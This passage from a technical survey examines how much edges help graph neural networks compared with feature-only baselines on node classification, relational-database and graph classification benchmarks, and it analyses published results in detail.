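Tuning also improved on the published score of 61.0 on the seventh dataset, CiteSeer, but the MLP still scored well below most GNNs. Katsman and colleagues conclude that the graph adds little on five of the seven datasets, all except Cora and CiteSeer. On Coauthor Physics, the tuned MLP beat all but one of the GNNs they list. The best GNNs still led on the other datasets, with 95.8% on both Amazon Photo and Coauthor CS.

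The low MLP scores on the Amazon and Coauthor graphs come from Shchur and colleagues. They picked each model's settings by its average accuracy on Cora and CiteSeer, then used those settings on every dataset. The MLP therefore scored 44.9% on Amazon Computers without being tuned for that dataset. In the same table, logistic regression, which is roughly an MLP without its hidden layer, scored 64.1% from the same features, so the product reviews clearly held more information than the MLP had extracted.

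Tuning may not explain the whole rise to 82.6%, because the two papers may have used different training splits. Shchur and colleagues trained on 20 nodes per class, which is 200 of the 13,752 products. Katsman and colleagues do not state what split they used for their MLP. They also copied the GNN scores in their main tables from other papers, because tuning every model would have exceeded their computing budget.

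On PubMed, the tuned MLP probably trained on far more labels than most of the GNNs in its column. Six of the eight GNN scores listed for PubMed lie between 78% and 81%, while the other two are 87.8% and 91.4%, which suggests that the models trained on different amounts of data. The standard split has only 60 labelled papers, and *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines* (Luo, Shi and Wu, 2024) reports that even a carefully tuned GCN reaches just 81.1% on it. It would be remarkable for an MLP to reach the tuned MLP's 86.8% with the same 60 labels, but that is almost exactly what an MLP scores with about 9,500.

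### The same datasets on common splits

Two studies each tested both kinds of model on the same splits of the citation networks, one with few labels and one with many. Shchur and colleagues used 20 labelled nodes per class and averaged over 100 random splits. *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* used 48% of the nodes for training, over ten splits, and tuned all models on the same data.

| Dataset | MLP, few labels | GCN, few labels | Gap | MLP, many labels | GCN, many labels | Gap |
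|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 58.2 | 81.5 | 23.3 | 74.8 | 87.3 | 12.5 |
| CiteSeer | 59.1 | 71.9 | 12.8 | 72.4 | 76.7 | 4.3 |
| PubMed | 70.0 | 77.8 | 7.8 | 86.7 | 87.4 | 0.7 |

The near-tie on PubMed holds only with many labels. Even then, another GNN in the study reached 89.1%, 2.4 points ahead of the MLP. The large gap on Cora holds in both settings. CiteSeer is harder to categorize because its gap shrinks from 12.8 points to 4.3 as the labels increase. The two studies also tuned their models differently, so the number of labels may not explain all of the change.

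Katsman and colleagues' best evidence on the Amazon and Coauthor graphs comes from a second experiment, in which they tuned a GCN as well as the MLP.

### Adding features in steps

Katsman and colleagues tuned a GCN and an MLP on Amazon Computers with only 100 of each product's 767 features, then with 200, and so on. With 100 features, the GCN already scored over 85%, more than 30 points above the MLP. With all 767, the GCN scored only slightly higher, but the MLP had improved so much that the gap was less than 6 points.

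They repeated this on the other six datasets:

- On PubMed, the gap closed entirely.
- On Coauthor Physics, the MLP matched the GCN once it had 7,000 of the 8,415 features.
- On Coauthor CS, it overtook the GCN at 5,000 of 6,805.
- On Amazon Photo and CiteSeer, the gap narrowed considerably.
- On Cora, it stayed between 15 and 20 points at every step past 600 of the 1,433 features.

This experiment undercuts one of the paper's headline results, the tie between the MLP and the GCN at 82.6% on Amazon Computers in the main table. The tuned GCN beat that score with only 100 features, and with all of them it led the MLP by nearly 6 points. Since the MLP gets 17.4% of products wrong, the GCN makes up to a third fewer errors. That advantage is still much smaller than the old baseline implied.

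Katsman and colleagues interpret the closing gaps as a sign that features "leak" the graph. Their experiment measures how well features predict labels, not edges, so it doesn't establish this. If the added features include the word "laptop", for example, the word may help the MLP simply because it indicates the product's category, whether or not people buy laptops together. Under either explanation, the edges become less useful for classification. Telling the two apart would require testing whether the added features also predict which products are linked.

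The experiment used Cora as its negative control, a dataset where the features should not be able to replace the graph. Yet its gap of 15 to 20 points is larger than the 12.5 points in the many-label study and smaller than the 23.3 points in the few-label study. How much models need the graph on Cora evidently depends on how many of its papers have labels.

### Why few labels favour the graph

A feature-only model has to learn from labelled examples which words go with which class, and 20 examples per class may not contain all the useful words. If a word appears in 5% of one class's products and almost nowhere else, there is a 36% chance that none of the class's 20 labelled products contains it, and then the MLP learns nothing about it.

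A GNN receives the words of each product's neighbours as well as the product's own, so it gets many more words from the same labels than a model given only node features. Products in Amazon Computers have about 36 neighbours on average, and 78% of edges join products of the same class. With 20 labelled products per class, one round of averaging therefore draws on up to 560 more products from the class. A word that appears in 5% of the class's products would appear in about 28 of these.

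The edges also help at test time. A new product has only a 5% chance of containing the word, but there is a 77% chance that it or at least one of its about 28 neighbours from the same class does. This calculation treats the neighbours as independent, which overstates the benefit. More labels remove the first advantage but not this one, because the MLP eventually learns the word but still can't see the neighbours.

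Distillation helps to separate the role of the links from that of the node features. Researchers train a GNN, then train an MLP to imitate the GNN's predictions, including those on unlabelled nodes. The MLP never receives the links, but it learns from predictions that the links influenced. *VQGraph* (2023) compares several such methods. On Amazon Photo products held out of training, an ordinary MLP scored 77.4% and the GNN 90.6%. An MLP distilled by an older method, GLNN, scored 89.5%, and one distilled by the paper's own method scored 93.1%.

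So a rule that uses only the features does about as well on new products as this GNN, and by the strict definition, structure is not needed to reach that score on Amazon Photo. But training an MLP on the labels alone did not produce this rule, and the graph in effect supplied extra training data. A feature-only baseline that trails by 13 points therefore doesn't prove that the features lack the information.

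In *Understanding When Graph Convolutional Networks Help*, Subedi, Kerstetter and colleagues (2025) varied the number of labels on Amazon Computers while keeping the test set fixed. They scored models by macro-F1, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives in each class, then averages over classes so that small classes count as much as large ones.

| Share of training labels used | Logistic regression | GCN | Gap |
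|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (about 1,100) | 0.775 | 0.835 | 0.060 |
| 50% | 0.830 | 0.851 | 0.021 |
| 100% (about 11,000) | 0.833 | 0.853 | 0.020 |

The gap between the GCN and the features-only model shrinks as expected, then levels off. Its final size may depend as much on the GCN as on the edges, because Subedi and colleagues used a plain two-layer version. Luo and colleagues tuned a GCN on the same dataset, with 60% of the nodes for training, and raised its accuracy from a published 89.7% to 94.0%. A stronger GNN might therefore have kept a wider lead over the features-only model.

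The averages also hide large differences between classes. With 10% of the labels, the GCN raised the F1 score of one class from 0.661 to 0.889. Logistic regression had misclassified 21.8% of that class's products as belonging to a larger class, compared with only 2.3% for the GCN. But the GCN lowered the scores of two other classes by about 0.03. In one of these, only 51% of neighbours belonged to the same class. Gains and losses like these could cancel out, leaving the models tied on average.

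### When the GNN is the weaker model

An MLP sometimes beats a GCN, which might mean that the edges are useless or that the GCN uses them badly. *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* tested this with synthetic graphs that had Cora's features and varying levels of homophily. When 70% of edges joined nodes of the same class, the GCN scored 84.5% and the MLP 71.7%. When only 10% did, the GCN fell to 37.1%, while the MLP scored 74.9%.

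Another GNN, GraphSAGE, scored 72.9% on the graphs with low homophily. Unlike a GCN, it has separate weights for a node and its neighbours. The same pattern appears on several real datasets with low homophily: Texas, Wisconsin and Cornell, which are small networks of university web pages, and Actor, a network of actors.

| Dataset | Nodes | MLP | GCN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 183 | 81.9 | 59.5 | 82.4 |
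| Wisconsin | 251 | 85.3 | 59.8 | 81.2 |
| Cornell | 183 | 81.1 | 57.0 | 76.0 |
| Actor | 7,600 | 35.8 | 30.3 | 34.2 |

On these datasets, even GNNs designed for heterophily do about as well as the MLP, which gives little evidence that the edges help. The three web-page networks are too small to show whether they do. A test set of 20% of Texas has about 37 pages, so each page changes accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, and the MLP's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points across splits.

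Ritzert found the same pattern across the literature. In 57.3% of the papers that report results on Cornell, the highest MLP score in the literature beats every other kind of method in the paper. This comparison unfairly favors the MLP, because the highest of many noisy scores on such a small dataset is partly luck. The problem still matters in practice, since 42.4% of the 2025 conference papers that used at least one of five common benchmark groups used the older heterophilous group that includes Cornell.

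Luo and colleagues show how much a GCN can gain from a way to keep a node's own features apart. They added residual connections, which give the node's representation a weight matrix of its own:

$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(W_r h_i + W \sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} c_{ij}\, h_j\Big)$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the GCN's usual scaling for node degrees. If W is zero, this GCN ignores the edges. The nodes of the Roman-Empire dataset are the words of a Wikipedia article, and its edges join words that are adjacent or grammatically linked. Tuning raised the GCN's accuracy on this dataset from 73.7% to 91.3%, and removing the residual connections lowered it to 74.8%.

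This casts some doubt on the result for Coauthor CS, where Katsman and colleagues' MLP overtook their GCN. Trained on 60% of the nodes, Luo and colleagues' GCN reached 96.2% with residual connections and 94.7% without them. The MLP may therefore have led only because a plain GCN could not filter out unhelpful neighbours.

The results on Coauthor Physics are also inconclusive. Luo and colleagues' GCN reached 97.5% accuracy, against 94.8% for the tuned MLP, so it made about half as many errors. But if the MLP was trained on far fewer labels, the difference is little evidence that the edges helped, and we can't rule that out without knowing the MLP's split.

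### Tasks where more labels do not help

On some datasets, a feature-only model stays far behind no matter how many labels it has. Bazhenov and colleagues collected 14 prediction tasks on graphs from industry and other practical settings, most of which come with low-label and high-label splits (10% and 50% of nodes for training). Besides ResMLP, their feature-only models include LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Such boosted trees are popular in industry for data with numerical and categorical columns.

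| Task | LightGBM, 10% | GNN, 10% | LightGBM, 50% | GNN, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category of an H&M product (accuracy) | 39.7 | 69.2 | 47.3 | 79.3 |
| Home region of a Pokec user (accuracy) | 4.9 | 46.5 | 5.1 | 50.1 |
| Views of a Twitch user (R²) | 13.4 | 75.6 | 13.4 | 77.1 |
| Views of an artist (R²) | 32.5 | 56.0 | 36.4 | 61.0 |

R² is the percentage of the variation in the target that a model explains. The GNN in the first two rows is a graph transformer restricted to each node's neighbours, and the GNN in the other two is a GCN. In all four rows the gap is slightly larger with 50% of the labels than with 10%.

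In the Pokec task, the model has to place each user of a social network in one of 183 regions. Always guessing the most common region gives 3.8% accuracy, and LightGBM reaches only 5.1%, so the user profiles contain almost no usable information about location. A feature-only model could not make up for this with more labelled users. A user's friends, however, tend to live in the same region.

In the matched comparison, every GNN also beat ResMLP on all 14 tasks with the low-label split. Bazhenov and colleagues deliberately looked for tasks where the graph helps, so these results cannot show how common such tasks are. They do show that the ties on PubMed or Cornell are specific to those datasets rather than true of graph learning in general.

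### Large gaps that come from weak baselines

Replacing ResMLP with a different feature-only model removes one of these gaps. In the larger of two road networks, where the task is to predict the average speed on each road segment, ResMLP explained 46.5% of the variation and the best GNN 53.4%. XGBoost, another boosted-tree model, explained 53.8% without using the edges, so the GNN's 7-point lead over ResMLP need not come from the edges.

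The edges still carried some information. LightGBM rose from 52.7% to 55.3% when it also received summaries of the neighbouring segments' features. The edges are therefore probably worth closer to 2 or 3 points than 7 on this task, and the rest reflects neural networks' difficulty with this kind of data.

*Learning Posterior Predictive Distributions for Node Classification from Synthetic Graph Priors* (2026) reports a much larger gap between NodePFN, a pretrained graph model, and TabPFN, a pretrained model for ordinary tables. On Coauthor CS, NodePFN scored 91.6% and TabPFN 48.3%. The edges probably explain only part of this 43-point gap, because Shchur and colleagues' MLP scored 88.3% on the same dataset without using the edges and with only 20 labels per class, and their logistic regression scored 86.4%. The TabPFN runs used only subsets of the dataset's 6,805 features, so the model may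 have missed many of the useful keywords.

The choice of features can matter as much as the choice of model. On Roman-Empire, the MLP in *Beyond Fixed Features* (2026) scored 44.3% with features made specially for the dataset and 76.4% on the same labels with features from the language model RoBERTa. Any estimate of what the edges add therefore applies only to the features used. If an encoder processes each word in the context of its sentence, its features will already contain information about the node's neighbours, because adjacent words are linked in this graph.

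### Relational databases

*Position Paper* (Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues, 2025) lists relational databases among the important areas that graph benchmarks neglect. These databases store data in linked tables. A shop might have tables for customers, products and purchases, with each purchase row referring to a customer and a product. To turn this into a graph, researchers make each row a node and each reference an edge.

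*RelBench* (2024) compares a GNN over the linked tables with LightGBM on a single table. The scores below are test AUC, where random guessing scores 50.

| Task | LightGBM | GNN |
|---|---|---|
| Will an Amazon customer become inactive? | 52.2 | 70.4 |
| Will an Amazon product become inactive? | 62.5 | 82.8 |
| Will an Avito user visit several adverts? | 53.1 | 66.2 |
| Will an Avito user click on several adverts? | 53.6 | 65.9 |

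The links clearly help here. A customer's own row contains little about past behaviour because the database stores that history in other tables. LightGBM's scores of 52 to 54 on three of the tasks are barely better than chance.

In practice, though, most analysts would first calculate useful columns from the other tables, such as the number of purchases in the past month, and add them to the customer's row. This feature engineering gives LightGBM some of the information in the links without a GNN. The single-table comparison therefore shows that the linked rows matter, but not that using them requires a GNN.

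*Boosting Relational Deep Learning with Pretrained Tabular Models* (2025) adds stronger baselines, including LightGBM with and without engineered features. Its method, LightRDL, combines a pretrained tabular model with a GNN and had the lowest error on five of six RelBench regression tasks. This suggests that engineered columns and message passing each capture information the other misses.

*RelBench v2* (2026) adds tasks in which a model predicts a number. It also reports the error from always giving the same answer, such as the average or the median, which is needed to interpret the gaps between models.

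| Quantity to predict | Best constant answer | LightGBM | GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating in an Amazon review | 0.547 | 0.547 | 0.549 |
| A user's birth year | 5.588 | 5.752 | 5.224 |
| Formula 1 qualifying position | 5.342 | 7.048 | 5.312 |
| Formula 1 race position | 4.822 | 8.377 | 3.139 |
| Price in an H&M purchase | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.004 |

LightGBM and the GNN tie on Amazon ratings, but neither beats the constant answer. Because both failed to learn anything useful, their tie doesn't show that the links are redundant. A better model might still find information in either the features or the links.

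For race positions, the GNN's test error is less than half of LightGBM's, mostly because LightGBM does far worse than a constant prediction. The validation errors were much closer, at 2.779 for the GNN and 3.167 for LightGBM. For qualifying positions, LightGBM had the lower validation error, at 4.411 against the GNN's 5.190, but it did much worse than the GNN on the test data, where the GNN barely beat a constant prediction. These two test gaps are due more to how poorly LightGBM's rules carried over to the test data than to the value of the links.

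The result for prices is much clearer. LightGBM did no better than the constant answer, while the GNN cut the error by almost three quarters. A likely reason is that other purchases of the same product show roughly what it costs, and a GNN can reach those purchases through the product's row.

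## Graph classification compared with unordered sets of nodes and simple descriptors

In 2020, Federico Errica and colleagues published an early large-scale test of feature-only models for graph classification. They ran more than 47,000 experiments with five GNNs on nine datasets and compared the GNNs with baselines that added up information over a graph's nodes and ignored its edges.

Errica and colleagues also wanted to correct how researchers chose hyperparameters. Some earlier papers had reported validation scores in place of test scores, as Bechler-Speicher and colleagues note in their 2025 position paper. Errica and colleagues used nested evaluation, in which they split each dataset into ten parts and used each part once as the test set, choosing the hyperparameters for that round using only the other nine parts.

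Reporting only the best score from many settings can inflate accuracy noticeably on small datasets. Proteins has 1,113 graphs, so an accuracy of 75% typically varies by about 1.3 points by chance. If someone tried 32 equally good settings with independent errors and reported only the best score, that score would be nearly 3 points too high on average.

Von Moos and colleagues reprint the 2020 accuracies for four of the datasets, with standard deviations over the ten parts:

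| Dataset | Baseline without edges | Best GNN |
|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 75.8 (3.7) | 73.7 (3.5) |
| IMDB-B | 70.8 (5.0) | 71.2 (3.9) |
| COLLAB | 70.2 (1.5) | 75.6 (2.3) |
| REDDIT-B | 82.2 (3.0) | 89.9 (1.9) |

The baseline beat every GNN on Proteins and Enzymes. Its 2.1-point lead on Proteins could be due to chance, but the GNNs gained nothing measurable from the edges. On COLLAB and REDDIT-B, the best GNN was well ahead, even though the baseline there received node degrees, which depend on the edges.

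### One network with and without edges

The baseline that won on Proteins and Enzymes had a different architecture from the GNNs. It might have won because it was easier to train, and then its success would be little evidence about the edges. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues addressed this in 2024 by training the same GNN twice on each dataset, once on the real graphs and once on the same nodes with every edge removed. The GNN had three rounds of message passing and separate weights for a node and its neighbours, so it could ignore the edges.

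In another case of graph overfitting, removing the edges raised accuracy from 67.4% to 74.1% on Proteins and from 55.2% to 64.1% on Enzymes, averaged over ten runs.

The size of the effect on Proteins is less certain. In a broader experiment, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues tuned the same kind of network, GraphConv, and three other GNNs on 11 datasets. For nine of them, they used the nested protocol from 2020, with three random seeds for each of the ten parts. The scores below are accuracies, except for mol-hiv (AUC) and mol-pcba (average precision).

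| Dataset | DeepSets (no edges) | GraphConv | Best of four GNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins | 74.1 | 73.1 | 73.9 |
| Enzymes | 64.2 | 58.2 | 60.9 |
| D&D | 77.5 | 72.5 | 74.5 |
| NCI1 | 72.8 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| IMDB-B | 70.0 | 69.6 | 73.1 |
| IMDB-M | 48.2 | 47.5 | 49.0 |
| Collab | 71.2 | 73.5 | 75.3 |
| Reddit-B | 80.9 | 83.2 | 90.6 |
| Reddit-5k | 52.1 | 50.0 | 56.4 |
| mol-hiv | 69.5 | 78.2 | 80.5 |
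| mol-pcba | 15.0 | 20.5 | 29.1 |

In this experiment, GraphConv trailed DeepSets by only 1 point on Proteins, compared with almost 7 in the first experiment, so most of the first gap probably came from the settings or the split. The gap on Enzymes was still 6 points, and the gap on D&D was similar. DeepSets beat all four GNNs on these three protein datasets but on none of the other eight. On the two large molecular datasets, mol-hiv and mol-pcba, the GNNs did far better than DeepSets.

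Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also added edges between low-degree nodes to make the degrees more even, and marked them so the network could distinguish them from the original edges. This raised GraphConv to 75.5% on Proteins, slightly above DeepSets. They take this as a sign that the original edges are informative but the GNNs had used them badly. However, the added edges also let distant nodes exchange features, which could help even if the original edges were useless.

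Enzymes has only 600 graphs in six classes, and its published scores vary widely. In a 2025 position paper, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues compare scores from twelve years of papers. Simple GCN-based models often scored over 60% in early papers, but some papers from 2023 and 2024 report less than 30% for similar models. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues attribute the variation to inconsistent splits and poor settings, including one study that stopped training after 100 passes through the data.

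### Real bonds and an arbitrary graph

Removing the edges takes away the information in them, but it also stops the nodes from exchanging features. Another control replaces the real edges with uninformative ones. The position paper did this with Cayley graphs, which are built from mathematical groups and have edges unrelated to a molecule's bonds. Every node in a Cayley graph has the same degree, and the ones the paper used connect any two nodes in a few steps.

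Bechler-Speicher and colleagues trained three GNNs on three molecular datasets from the Open Graph Benchmark. The models predicted whether a molecule inhibits HIV (MolHIV), crosses from the blood into the brain (MolBBBP) or blocks an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease (MolBACE). The scores are AUC, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model and graph | MolHIV | MolBBBP | MolBACE |
|---|---|---|---|
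| DeepSets, no edges | 63.8 (1.1) | 64.9 (0.7) | 51.8 (2.9) |
| GraphConv, real bonds | 68.2 (1.8) | 64.1 (4.5) | 63.2 (4.6) |
| GraphConv, Cayley graph | 67.9 (0.8) | 61.6 (4.5) | 56.9 (7.5) |
| GIN, real bonds | 69.7 (2.6) | 66.7 (1.3) | 53.4 (4.5) |
| GIN, Cayley graph | 68.6 (1.4) | 58.4 (4.0) | 56.9 (12.4) |
| GAT, real bonds | 67.2 (1.3) | 66.6 (1.1) | 53.2 (1.3) |
| GAT, Cayley graph | 67.8 (3.5) | 60.3 (2.5) | 62.8 (4.8) |

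GIN adds up neighbours' representations and passes the result through a small MLP, and GAT uses attention to weight the neighbours.

The position paper reports that the Cayley graph matched or beat the real graph in 5 of 9 comparisons. This count depends on what qualifies as a match. The Cayley graph had the higher average in only three comparisons, and the other two are presumably the MolHIV pairs in which it trailed by 0.3 and 1.0 points. If a match is any gap smaller than the larger of the two standard deviations, the count rises to seven. The remaining two comparisons are both on MolBBBP, where GIN and GAT scored 8.4 and 6.3 points higher with the real bonds.

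Each score is the average of only three runs. The paper also notes that GraphConv did best on MolBBBP with no graph, but it scored 64.9 without a graph against 64.1 with one, and the 64.1 average has a standard error of about 2.6 points. GIN and GAT with real bonds both scored higher than GraphConv did in either case.

The models were also weak. GraphConv scored 68.2 on MolHIV, 10 points below the 78.2 that Bechler-Speicher and colleagues reported in 2024 for the same kind of network, and below even their 69.5 for DeepSets. The best MolHIV score that von Moos and colleagues list is 80.8, from a pretrained model called Uni-Mol. On MolBACE, several scores are close to the 50 that guessing would give. Replacing the bonds can't lower a score much if the network has learned little from the molecule, so these ties are weak evidence that the bonds are uninformative. In the stronger 2024 results,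 using the edges added about 9 points to GraphConv's score on MolHIV.

In the table, all three GNNs with a Cayley graph beat DeepSets on MolHIV by about 4 points or more, although none of these models had any information about the bonds. This is probably because the position paper's DeepSets was GraphConv on an empty graph. If such a network applies only a linear step after summing the nodes, as in the 2024 paper, its score for a molecule is a sum of separate scores for the atoms. It can't learn, for example, that nitrogen matters only when chlorine is also present. Message passing over any connected graph allows such combinations, and so does the full version of DeepSets, which has a second network after the sum. A GNN's lead over a restricted set model may therefore come partly from using the features better.

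Edges clearly matter in another experiment from the position paper. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues trained a model on three datasets at once, with and without edges. On PCQM4Mv2, where the task is to predict the energy gap between two electron orbitals of a molecule, removing the edges almost tripled the error, from 0.136 to 0.392. On another dataset, the task is to identify the type of a malicious program from a graph of its function calls. The nodes in these graphs have no features, and removing the edges reduced accuracy from 83.2% to 20.0%, about the same as for an untrained network.

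### Describing a graph with invariants

The comparisons so far all depend on how well someone trained a GNN. Von Moos and colleagues avoid this by giving graph invariants to XGBoost, a boosted-tree model. Graph invariants are numbers that depend only on the pattern of edges and not on the order in which the nodes are listed. Formally, a function I is an invariant if I(G) = I(H) whenever G and H are the same graph with the nodes renamed.

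One example is the Wiener index, which chemists have used since 1947. It adds up the shortest-path distances between all pairs of nodes, so among molecules with the same number of atoms, more compact ones have a lower index. Without their hydrogens, butane and isobutane both have four carbon atoms and three bonds. In butane the carbons form a chain, with three pairs at distance 1, two at distance 2 and one at distance 3, so the index is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. In isobutane one carbon is bonded to the other three, which gives three pairs at distance 1 and three at distance 2, so the index is 3 + 6 = 9.

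Von Moos and colleagues gave XGBoost four kinds of input, separately and in combination:

- **Summed features** are the totals of the node features over the whole graph. If the edges have features, such as bond types, these count too.
- **Aggregated features** are totals taken after each node has collected its neighbours' features, then its neighbours' neighbours' features, and so on. This imitates message passing without any trained weights.
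- **All invariants** includes the Wiener index and dozens of other numbers, among them the numbers of nodes and edges.
- **The expressive subset** has four invariants (five for datasets with large or dense graphs), chosen because together they distinguish as many difficult pairs of graphs as the full set.

In symbols, the aggregated features are the sums

$$\sum_j (A^i X)_j$$

for successive values of i, placed side by side. Ethanol and dimethyl ether show how the inputs differ. Without hydrogens, ethanol is the chain C–C–O and dimethyl ether is C–O–C.

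| Input | Ethanol | Dimethyl ether |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms (carbon, oxygen) | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Wiener index | 4 | 4 |
| Neighbours, summed over all atoms (carbon, oxygen) | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The two molecules have the same atom counts, and because both are chains of three nodes, every invariant is the same too. Only the aggregated features differ, because they depend on which atoms are adjacent. Invariants are computed from the graph's structure alone, so they miss anything that depends on where the features are in the graph.

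### Results on 26 datasets

Von Moos and colleagues tuned XGBoost for each input on 26 datasets, with 150 rounds of automated search each time. They used nested evaluation for the smaller datasets. The first seven rows below give accuracy or AUC in per cent, and the last three give errors, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Summed features | Aggregated features | All invariants | Aggregated + invariants |
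|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACE | 82.6 | 82.8 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| PROTEINS | 76.6 | 76.7 | 74.2 | 77.3 |
| HIV | 74.0 | 74.4 | 71.5 | 77.0 |
| NCI1 | 69.7 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 80.0 |
| COLLAB | 58.7 | 74.7 | 79.8 | 79.9 |
| IMDB-B | 56.1 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| REDDIT-B | 77.8 | 88.1 | 90.3 | 90.5 |
| ZINC | 0.618 | 0.525 | 1.319 | 0.445 |
| PCQM4Mv2 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.740 | 0.152 |
| Flow (hard) | 8.25 | 5.20 | 9.20 | 5.26 |

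On BACE, the summed features do as well as anything else, and von Moos and colleagues recommend a smaller model for this dataset. The invariants alone, which contain no atom types, do just as well, so either source is enough on its own. Combining them adds nothing, which suggests that they carry much the same information about the label, and this could be something as simple as the size of the molecule.

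The result on Proteins is nearly the same, which supports the comparisons with GNNs. Using the edges adds at most one percentage point to a score of 76.6%, well within the variation between folds. On NCI1, aggregation adds almost 9 points.

The social datasets have no node features, so von Moos and colleagues gave every node the number 1. The summed feature is then the number of nodes. On REDDIT-B, this number alone predicts the kind of Reddit forum with 77.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing between the two classes. A GNN that scores 80% there may have learned little more than how many users took part in a thread. On IMDB-B, the number of nodes alone gives only 56.1% accuracy.

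Whether a dataset needs structure can also depend on which label one predicts. QM9 has about 131,000 small molecules and 12 properties to predict for each. Adding the invariants to the aggregated features cuts the average error from 6.12 to 4.06, compared with 9.08 for the summed features, and von Moos and colleagues single out QM9 for its large gains. But one property, a measure of how far the electrons spread out, accounts for 94% of the summed-feature error because its values are so large. The results for individual properties differ sharply:

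| QM9 property | Summed features | Summed + invariants | Aggregated + invariants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the electrons | 102.1 | 42.8 | 35.2 |
| Dipole moment | 0.763 | 0.651 | 0.585 |
| Gap between orbital energies (eV) | 0.363 | 0.232 | 0.180 |
| Internal energy at absolute zero (eV) | 0.76 | 2.20 | 2.86 |

Adding the invariants to XGBoost's inputs nearly triples its error on internal energy, and the same thing happens with three closely related energies. A molecule's total energy depends mostly on which atoms it has, and the extra columns evidently led the trees to rely less on this. The result resembles the graph overfitting that Bechler-Speicher and colleagues found in GNNs, although XGBoost does no message passing. Molecules with the same atoms do differ somewhat in energy, so a better model could still gain from the structure.

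Von Moos and colleagues warn that a gain from adding invariants only hints that structure matters and can't be attributed directly to it. One reason is that their invariants include the number of nodes, which a set model can count without edges. Another is that extra columns change how the trees fit the features they already had, as seen with the internal energies.

### Comparison with published models

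Von Moos and colleagues trained XGBoost on aggregated features and all invariants, then compared it with published results for GNNs and transformers on three families of benchmarks. The families were four TUDataset collections, three molecular datasets, and two peptide tasks from the Long Range Graph Benchmark, which is meant to test whether models can use information from distant nodes. XGBoost was not significantly worse than the best method in any family.

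The statistical test has little power, as the paper acknowledges. It ranks the methods on each dataset and rules one out only if its average rank is far enough below the best. With 20 methods and two peptide tasks, that gap has to be at least 15.6 places, so almost no method could be ruled out. The scores are more persuasive. XGBoost came sixth of 20 on both peptide tasks, and on one of them its error was 0.2476, very close to the best of 0.2449. Several of the models it beat are graph transformers designed for this kind of problem.

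The case for parity on TUDataset is weaker because the test includes only methods with scores on all four datasets, which leaves out the strongest published results on two of them. GSN, a GNN that counts small patterns of edges, scored 85.5% on COLLAB and 77.8% on IMDB-B, compared with 79.7% and 71.4% for XGBoost. Part of that gap may come from a more generous evaluation, because the source of the GSN scores also reports 80.2% for GIN on COLLAB, where Errica and colleagues had found 75.6%.

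On the molecular datasets, XGBoost had the highest score on BBBP, at 74.1, but came ninth of 12 on HIV. Von Moos and colleagues made their own split for BBBP and copied the other methods' scores from an earlier paper, so the molecules in the test sets may differ.

XGBoost's clearest win was on three new datasets of maximum-flow problems. Each graph is a network whose edges have limited capacities, and the task is to predict how much can flow from one node to another. The scores are mean absolute errors.

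| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph transformer | 4.27 | 6.38 | 6.48 |
| GIN | 3.44 | 9.60 | 9.51 |
| XGBoost, aggregated features + invariants | 1.83 | 5.30 | 5.26 |
| XGBoost, aggregated features only | 1.77 | 5.16 | 5.20 |
| XGBoost, summed features only | 3.65 | 8.08 | 8.25 |

Von Moos and colleagues present this as a success for their invariant baseline, but the aggregated features do slightly better without the invariants. Computing those features requires no training, so the two neural networks probably had poor settings. A model can also predict flow fairly well without solving the problem. For example, if the node features mark where the flow starts, one of the aggregated features is the number of edges at that node, which limits how much flow can leave it.

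The flow results also conflict with the paper's recommendation to assume that structure probably plays only a marginal role if invariants don't improve on the features. On the medium flow problems, adding invariants to the summed features raises the error from 8.08 to 9.24, but aggregation lowers it to 5.16, so the structure is clearly important. The location of the large capacities is what matters, and the invariants leave out capacities. Similarly, on a set of small electronic circuits, invariants reduce the relative error only from 0.74 to 0.69, while aggregation alone reduces it to 0.20. Researchers should therefore conclude that a dataset's edges add little only if neither invariants nor aggregation improves on the features.

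### Recognising a dataset from its graphs

Von Moos and colleagues also tested whether invariants could identify which dataset a graph came from. They sampled 1,000 graphs from each of the 26 datasets and trained XGBoost to predict the source. It was right 61.2% of the time, compared with 3.8% for random guessing. It could not have reached 100%, because some datasets, such as the two peptide tasks, contain the same graphs with different labels.

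Most of this accuracy came from size. XGBoost still reached 55.9% with only the number of nodes, the number of edges and the sum of squared degrees. On eight datasets from different fields, these three numbers gave 98.9% accuracy, and the invariants raised this only to 99.6%.

To remove the effect of size, von Moos and colleagues compared pairs of molecular datasets using only graphs that matched on all three numbers. Guessing would then give 50%. Accuracy in telling the two datasets apart ranged from 57.9% for HIV and PCBA to 88.7% for BACE and PCBA. The molecules in BACE evidently have an unusual structure for their size.

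This matters for models trained on several datasets at once. Von Moos and colleagues trained a GIN on each pair of 12 datasets, with all node features replaced by a constant. On 10 of the 12, performance tended to be worse when the other dataset in the pair was easier to tell apart from it. But changing the other dataset also changed the task that came with it, so the difference in structure may not have been the cause.

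### Why distinguishing more graphs did not improve predictions

Much research on GNNs aims to make them more expressive, meaning able to distinguish more pairs of graphs. Ordinary message passing can't distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles if all the nodes have the same features, because every node in both graphs has two identical neighbours. Invariants such as the number of triangles can distinguish them, since the ring has none and the other graph has two.

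The BREC test set contains 400 pairs of graphs that ordinary message passing can't distinguish. The full set of invariants separates 292 of them, and so does the expressive subset of four. The best GNN in the comparison separates 281.

This ability does not by itself determine how well a model predicts, since the four invariants often do much worse than the full set. In a set of 50,000 generated graphs for an optimisation problem, aggregated features alone give an error of 2.46. Adding the four invariants gives 2.48, while adding the full set gives 1.55. On COLLAB, which uses the slightly different sets for dense graphs, the full set scores 79.8% and the expressive subset 74.9%, although both separate the same number of BREC pairs.

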